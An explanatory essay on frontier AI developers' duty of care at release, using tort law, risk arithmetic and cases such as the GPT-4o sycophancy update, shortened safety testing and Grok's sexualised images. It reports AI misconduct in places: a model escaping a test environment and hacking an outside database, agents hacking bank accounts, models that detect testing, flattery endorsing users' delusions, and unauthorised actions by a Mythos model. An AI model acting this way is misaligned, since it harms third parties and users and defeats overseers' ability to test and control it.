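# The duty of care of frontier AI developers when they release capable systems

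## What does it mean to say a developer owes a duty of care at release?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A release happens when such a company makes a model, or an update to one, available to people outside the company. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and manufacturers owe one to the people who use their goods. Frontier developers differ mostly in how many people their products reach. By February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

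### How a model reaches the public

A model is a huge array of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with roughly random weights, runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model that can do little except continue a piece of text. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding it for producing them.

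A model's weights are largely opaque even to the people who trained it, so developers have to test the model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. Some evaluations measure capability (could the model help a novice make a biological weapon?) and others measure propensity (how often does it encourage suicide when a user is suicidal?). Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Then they build it into a system with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers.

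Ramakrishnan's law-review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes hosted services as the usual way to release frontier models. The developer keeps control of the weights, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. A developer can instead post the weights online for anyone to download, copy and modify. There are also options in between, such as giving trusted researchers more access than the public or widening access in steps (a staged release). Anthropic did something like this with a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, giving it first to a limited group that included those responsible for critical infrastructure.

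A model can also do harm without being released. In internal deployment, developers use their own models inside the company, mainly to speed up AI research and often before the public sees them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database, which Ramakrishnan calls the first known case of its kind. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR for the view that testing shortly before public release comes too late, because risk arises earlier, in development and internal use. That seems right, so the duty of care has to begin before release. Still, the number of people at risk jumps at release, and someone has to decide then whether to go ahead.

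### Which steps a developer can undo

| Step | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | It can retrain or delete the model | Any theft of the weights, or any escape from the test environment |
| Internal deployment | It can switch the model off | Whatever the model has already done to outside systems |
| Hosted release | It can suspend users, block requests or withdraw the model | Harm already done, and what users have already learned or built |
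| Update to a hosted model | It can restore the previous version for everyone | Harm done while the update was live |
| Open-weight release | Almost nothing; it can only offer a corrected version | Every copy that others have downloaded |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. A host can roll out a fix to all its users, but corrected weights help only where other people choose to install them. Anyone with modest technical skill can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models itself, so this is not a closed-model developer criticizing its competitors. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*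 (2025) points out that a leak has the same effect as a deliberate release, because the developer cannot shut down what others build with the weights.

The distinction between hosted and open models is not sharp, for two reasons. First, other companies can train a smaller "student" model on a hosted model's outputs, which is called distillation, and withdrawing the original does not affect the students. Second, not everyone who can download an open model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish release from access in *Beyond Release*, since access also depends on having the computers and the skill. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They also list benefits of openness: outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their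 own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt the model to their needs. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against these benefits.

### The legal duty and the moral duty

In common-law countries, the legal duty already exists without a special AI statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid harming other people or their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not require a contract. The House of Lords established this for manufacturers in 1932, when it held that a ginger beer maker owed a duty to the final consumer, who had no way of finding a defect before drinking it. A court must decide separately whether a developer breached the duty and whether the breach caused the injury.

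The legal duty doesn't cover every harm, though. Suppose a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, or a carelessly released chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversations that cause severe distress. Ramakrishnan argues that neither victim could recover damages under existing negligence doctrine, because the law imposes a duty to guard against purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. It is even harder to sue over damage to elections or public information.

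The moral duty is what a developer owes whether or not any court would enforce it. It covers the defrauded customer and the distressed child. It also applies before anything has gone wrong. A company that recklessly releases a model that happens to cause no harm has no damages to pay, but it has still treated people badly. The duty also includes looking for harms. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) compares developers with fiduciaries, people such as trustees who hold power on behalf of someone who relies on them. A fiduciary who could have discovered a harm but did not look has already failed. By the same reasoning, a developer that designs its systems so that it cannot see the harms they do is evading its duty, although a design that really serves users' privacy legitimately limits what the developer must know.

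The comparison is useful, but it doesn't explain a duty to strangers, because it rests on the reliance that developers cultivate in their users. If a user empties a stranger's bank account with a chatbot's help, the stranger never relied on the developer. That duty needs another basis, and the obvious candidate is that the developer helped put strangers at risk.

The legal and moral duties can even conflict. The moral duty requires developers to investigate and disclose risks, but Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from doing so. The two duties are closest in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers. Its findings include the statement that collective safety depends in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is very nearly the ethical argument, though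 the finding creates no new right to sue.

### Four kinds of harm

"Harm" covers quite different events here, and the developer's part in them differs.

A chatbot may harm its user, for example by giving bad medical advice or, as the plaintiffs allege in Raine v. OpenAI (filed in August 2025), by encouraging a teenager to kill himself. Because the developer's own product does the damage, the comparison with a defective good is fairly close.

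The user may also be the one who harms someone else. People use AI systems to make sexual deepfakes, run scams and break into computers. The developer did not choose these wrongs, so the question is how far its responsibility extends. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can hack into a crypto wallet. It would be odd to blame the developer merely for releasing a good tutor, but much less odd if it had skipped the safeguards that would have stopped a plain request for malicious code.

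An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision, may do harm that nobody asked for. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of an agent that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. In 2024 they also described a hypothetical computer worm that a model writes during testing and that escapes the test environment. The OpenAI incident two years later was different, but similar enough that it would be hard to argue in defence that the incident was unforeseeable.

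The last kind is catastrophe, which differs from the others in size. California's statute sets the threshold well short of extinction, at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill shows that the definition covers a developer's development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign group's summary of its model legislation, stresses that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb the loss from such an event, in which case compensation after the fact is not much of a remedy.

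Real cases do not always fit one category. In a suit filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges, roughly, that ChatGPT confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was plotting against him, and that he killed her. On this account, he was both a user harmed by the system and a user who harmed someone else. A catastrophe could likewise come about through a terrorist or an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues also recognise "systemic" risks, such as job losses. These mostly fall outside the argument below because they come from the spread of AI through the whole economy, and another month of testing on one model would do little about them.

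### The argument

The case for a special duty at release has four premises.

1. A release exposes very many people to risks that most of them have not knowingly accepted.
2. Exposing people to such risks needs a justification, and a stronger one as the expected harm grows.
3. The developer controls the release, knows more about the system than anyone else does, and profits from it.
4. More testing, and a slower release that the developer can reverse, would lower the expected harm at a proportionate cost.

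A developer owes more care when more people are exposed to its system, whether as users or as third parties.

The premise about acceptance is weaker than it may look. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström observes that OpenAI's chief executive, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might affect. But he does not conclude that each of them must agree, because giving everyone a veto would stop every large engineering project, and anything less than a veto is not really informed consent. He looks to democratic consent instead. The lack of individual consent therefore means that the developer needs to justify the release,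 but it does not settle whether the developer can.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated from 1 to 5 how responsible different groups are for dealing with 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models got median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all of the risks, while users and affected people were rated moderately responsible at most. Governments and standards bodies scored about as high as developers on most kinds of risk, so the survey gives some support to the view that developers bear heavy responsibility, but not sole responsibility. A developer may also know more about its model than anyone else and still know very little, since users and outside researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

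Most of the disagreement is over the premise about testing and cost. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. These are reasons to expect less from testing and to care more about being able to withdraw a release.

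Then there is the cost. Suppose that a system reaches *N* people, that a fault does harm *h* to each person it strikes, and that a round of tests lowers each person's chance of being struck by *d*. The tests prevent an expected harm of *N × d × h*. If they cost the developer a fixed sum *C*, then with enough users they are bound to be worth it, because the bill stays the same while the benefit grows. This is the simplest reason why care should rise with reach. But suppose the tests also hold up the release, and each person loses a benefit *b* by waiting. The tests are now worth it only if

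*N × d × h > C + N × b*

Dividing both sides by *N* makes the developer's cost negligible when *N* is very large, leaving a comparison between *d × h* and *b* that doesn't depend on reach. Wide use is therefore a strong argument for spending more on safety, but by itself a poor argument for waiting longer. Justifying a delay requires a further reason, such as that the harm is much graver than the lost benefit, or that it falls on people who would have gained nothing from the release.

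The argument therefore allows a developer to release a model once it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing it to such a level. The argument also doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction. Häggström's own case does, though he notes that more mundane risks might be reason enough to hold a model back. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction can accept all four premises because of fraud, suicides and hacked databases. The premises will probably seem too mild to people who think a takeover is likely, since they let a developer weigh a risk of harm against the burden of preventing it.

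## How does wide use turn a small fault into a large harm?

The case for a special duty starts from the number of people a release exposes to risk. If *N* people use a model and each has a probability *p* of suffering a certain harm from it, the expected number of cases is *N × p*.

The chance of at least one case takes another step. A single user escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, so that harm to one user makes harm to another neither more nor less likely, all *N* users escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that somebody comes to harm is whatever remains:

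*1 − (1 − p)^N*

Here is what happens with a harm that strikes one user in 100 million.

| Users | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 800 million | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1.2 billion | 12 | 99.999% |

Suppose a model has a fault with a 1 in 100 million chance of harming each user. A developer that tried the model on 1,000 people would almost certainly see nothing wrong. If it released the same model to 800 million users, it should expect eight cases of harm, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 3,000.

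ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users on 31 July 2026 (CTV News), and the latest figure is about 1.2 billion a week (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). These figures are probably too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that OpenAI researchers counted logins for people who signed in and browser cookies for people who didn't, so someone with two accounts, or a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. Even if the true number were only 600 million, the harm in the table would still affect six people on average, and the chance of at least one case would be 99.8%.

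It matters whether the risk *p* is per person or per use. Language models handle billions of queries a day, so a fault that appears once in 100 million queries would appear at least ten times a day.

### How many vulnerable people does a chatbot reach?

Real figures for *p* are scarce. The best-known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, the numbers given in The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*.

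These people brought a crisis to the chatbot, and many would have been in the same state without it. The figures don't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed. Estimating that would also require knowing how often the model replies badly to such people and how often a bad reply makes things worse. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to elicit bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 9% therefore can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate the number of bad replies a week.

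OpenAI acknowledged that the exposure figures are uncertain. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. Missed cases would make the count too low. Some users also appear in both groups, so the two totals cannot be added together. OpenAI said that its estimates might change materially as its methods and user population changed, which is a good reason not to multiply the 2025 percentages by 2026 user numbers.

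*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for "reality distortion potential", whose severe form includes confirming a user's delusion or supplying fabricated information. It found the severe form in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, the paper calculates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them.

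This is still potential harm. The researchers separately looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. The same multiplication gives 48,000 conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. But one person whose beliefs grow more distorted over time can account for many conversations, and the study could not observe what these users would have believed without a chatbot.

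The risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The formula can account for this by giving each user or query a separate probability, which makes the chance of at least one case 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). But an average can make a product look safe for everyone when it is safe for programmers and fairly dangerous for someone having a breakdown. Developers also can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem, because users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual.

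### What can a clean test rule out?

A developer would like to find such faults before release. Surgeons face a similar problem when they have done an operation many times without a disaster. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a statistical rule for such cases, called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

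The rule follows from the formula above. A fault with rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of never occurring in *n* independent trials. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. A fault with a higher rate would occur at least once in more than 95% of test runs of that length.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 trials and sees no failures. It can then rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence. If 800 million people each use the system once, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 80,000 failures. This is an upper bound, and the true rate might be zero, but the developer can't tell which from these trials. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure. Lowering the upper bound to one expected failure among 800 million users would take 2.4 billion, or three times as many trials as users.

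Even this is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. A developer's test prompts may not resemble what a frightened teenager types, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

There are ways to get more out of a test than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that the model refuses once might still work one time in 500. They estimate this probability for every test query. Then they take the ten most dangerous queries, work out how quickly queries become rarer as they become more dangerous, and extend the trend to the much larger number of queries that the model will face in use. (The trend is close to a straight line if one converts each probability *p*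 into −log(−log *p*) and plots the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.)

Researchers tested this kind of forecast on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is better than assuming a model is safe because testing found no failures. But 90,000 queries is a tiny fraction of a day's traffic, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their failed attempts as real ones do.

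### Why don't the errors average out?

Unlike the independent failures discussed so far, a model's failures are often correlated, because every copy has the same weights. Replies vary because the software picks words partly at random, but the underlying tendencies are the same everywhere. An update to a hosted model changes every copy at once, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

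Correlation doesn't change the expected number of cases, but it makes them more likely to occur together. Suppose an update has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a flaw that harms one user in 100,000. With 800 million users, there is a 99% chance that the flaw harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms 8,000 people, so the expected number of victims is 80. The formula for at least one case doesn't work across these users, because their risks all depend on whether the same update is flawed, but it does work across independent updates. A developer that ships 100 such updates, each with its own independent 1% risk, has a 63% chance of shipping at least one with a flaw.

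Compare this with asking many human advisers. Each makes mistakes, but partly different ones, and Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that averaging their estimates cancels the independent part of the errors while keeping what they all correctly perceive. If each of *k* advisers has errors of variance *v*, and any two advisers' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

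*v × (r + (1 − r)/k)*

Adding advisers drives the error towards zero when their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but doesn't reduce it when their errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1). A million people who consult the same model are close to the perfectly correlated case.

Consulting different companies' models may help only a little, because their errors can be strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three advisers cuts the typical error by about 32% if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 8% if it is 0.77.

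That comparison is probably too harsh on the models. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three, so surprising events would make even entirely separate forecasters wrong together. The human figure also comes from earlier research that used different questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline for independence, which depends on the choice of models and questions. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors correlate across companies, and more strongly within a company and among larger models. Switching providers probably helps somewhat, but less than one would expect from the number of brands.

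The shared errors also can't do much damage unless people absorb them. Spiro tested for this by following 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for everyone's movement towards the truth, he found no detectable pull towards the models' forecasts. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much better than these models and so had little reason to defer to them, unlike a person asking a chatbot about a rash.

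Researchers also disagree about whether sharing one model is worse than using many different ones. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and yet leave society worse off when they all adopt it. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the programs err independently, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same program and it judges each applicant the same way every time, one good applicant in ten is rejected everywhere. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same, but they fall on fewer people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), however, Hedden and Raghavan doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of such exclusion, even though Raghavan helped formalise the worry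 in 2021.

When many people use the same model, one advantage is that a correction also reaches all of them, faster than anyone could retrain hundreds of thousands of human advisers. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

### Don't the benefits grow too?

Benefits also grow with the number of users, which is why reach dropped out of the earlier comparison between testing and delay. A chatbot that does more good than harm among 1,000 typical users should also do so among 800 million, even with eight victims among them. Both effects also need to be counted among the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal intent. If talking to ChatGPT pushed one in 1,000 of them closer to suicide and talked another one in 1,000 out of it, each group would number 1,200 people a week. OpenAI's figures don't include either rate.

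Delaying a release can prolong the harm that the delay is meant to prevent. If OpenAI had held back its October update for a month, people in a suicidal crisis would have kept using a model that gave undesired replies almost three times as often as the updated one.

Wide use alone does not show that a product is harmful, but a developer with 800 million users cannot call a one-in-a-million harm unforeseeable. It can predict about 800 victims, even though it cannot name them. It also cannot rely on a trial that found no harm, even if the same trial would have satisfied a company with 1,000 customers. Adding up the gains and losses does not settle the moral question of whether small gains to everyone else can justify grave losses to a few.

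Reach changes the balance only when harm grows faster than the number of users, which can happen when failures are correlated. A country's crisis lines can probably cope with 8,000 additional callers spread over a year. If one bad update leads them all to call on the same night, many will not get through, and each caller is worse off because of the others.

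## What harm have hurried releases done so far?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 exposed ChatGPT users around the world to the same fault, sycophancy, within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* came out within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

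### The update that flattered everyone

In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The new signal and other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

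The updated model flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run four kinds of check before launch. Automated tests scored the model on fixed sets of questions. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. In-house experts chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to see how they rated and used it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for it either, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company launched the new version because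 of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and now describes that decision as the wrong call.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

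It is unclear whether haste was to blame. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline, and more of the same testing might even have made things worse, because a larger A/B test would probably have shown with greater confidence that people liked being flattered. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and testing, so it was partly checking that the model did what it had just been trained to do. A test designed for sycophancy, or a pause to find out what was bothering the expert testers, would have had a much better chance of catching the problem. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's second account, thinks the biggest mistake was giving the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to somebody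 would hold back many good ones.

The speed of the rollout probably did affect how many people encountered the fault. The A/B test had missed it, and two days of general use revealed it. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people in those two days, although OpenAI might also have taken longer to notice the fault with fewer people using the new version.

Nobody has measured the harm. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but did not say how many people were harmed, and the 500 million figure measures only reach. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide allege much more serious harm, but we can't infer from their allegations about particular users how this update affected everyone else.

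Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even where the only evidence was a proxy measurement or the testers' judgement. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to barely notice. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, which seems right for a product with 500 million users. It also acknowledged that its tests will never catch everything and that it had given little attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

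### Have developers cut their testing short?

The original GPT-4o also had a rushed launch. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited its tests for catastrophic risks to one week to meet a May launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited its staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

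OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the team behind the tests said that one week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to do it. He added that the team had rehearsed for weeks, and that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The company promised more time in future.

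The model's testing went beyond the week in question, since outside testers had worked with early versions from March. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May but did not publish its safety account, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), until 8 August.

The Post's article reports no harm from the rush, and the employees had expected the model to pass. Running the same tests for longer would not have prevented the model's flattery a year later, because the tests were for catastrophic risks and the flattery came from a later update.

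In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which retells the story, testers had six months for GPT-4, and a current tester called the change reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about it, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. That reply did little to address the shorter testing time. The report came out two weeks before the sycophantic update, and Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* lists the shorter testing among the moves that worried safety experts beforehand. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI's own accounts don't mention any cut in testing time, so a causal link is a guess.

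*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
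| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most such evaluations. Every period in the table is shorter. But the periods don't show a steady decline, since OpenAI gave METR three times as long with GPT-5, after the Financial Times story, as it had with GPT-4.5. Many developers disclose no period, so those in the table may not be typical.

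Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using tools they already have. They usually can't design a new test or repeat one that failed. For example, the safety lab Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release, and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. But Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests take up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model can also change so much in 20 business days that the testers end up examining something different from what the public gets.

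The length of a test period can understate how much testing was done. Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through thousands of hours of attempts to break their safeguards before launch in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The US government, the UK institute and other outside groups took part, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. That many hours can fit into a short test period, since 100 people working a 40-hour week put in 4,000 hours. More people can try more attacks, but they can't speed up an experiment whose design depends on the result of the previous one.

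Outside testers also depend on the developer's goodwill. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could read the model's unedited reasoning, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text it published. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. The Financial Times called this the first such exclusion for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had access, so Anthropic may have had reasons other than hurry, but it has not publicly explained the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that weeks earlier the institute had reported 17 unauthorised actions by the previous Mythos model in its tests. The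 British government replied that the institute continues to work closely with Anthropic.

Outside assessors may be getting better access. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the scheme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the scheme falls short of the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily.

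None of these reports links an injury to a shortened test. They are decent evidence that developers have released models knowing less about them than they could have, but weak evidence that this has harmed anyone so far.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Users could ask Grok's account to take the clothes off a woman in a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

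The New York Times, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, each estimated how many of these images were sexual. AI Forensics published its estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in nine days |
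| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of anyone, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, so its total includes some fairly innocent pictures. It is also not a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X (a court dismissed the case and an appeal was pending). But the New York Times' lower figure doesn't depend on the Center's count. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, and that 101 of the images the Center examined were sexualised images of children. Scaling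 up from the sample gives an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. With only 101 in the sample, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen that range.

This is the best-measured harm among these cases, because making a degrading picture of a real person without their consent and posting it publicly already injures them. The counts don't show how many different people were in the pictures, or how many had agreed. Some plainly had not, including a woman who wrote on X, "I didn't give you my permission".

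A lack of testing was probably not the cause, since anyone could have discovered the problem in minutes by typing the request. According to TechSpot, xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, which suggests a permissive design more than an oversight. A longer test period would have helped only if xAI had been willing to act on the results. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk argues that developers must build safeguards in from the start instead of adding them later.

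The harm from X's slow response is clearer. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Over the nine days counted by the New York Times, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day. By the lower estimate, about 200,000 of each day's images were sexualised images of women. At that rate, acting two days sooner would have prevented about 400,000 of them. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

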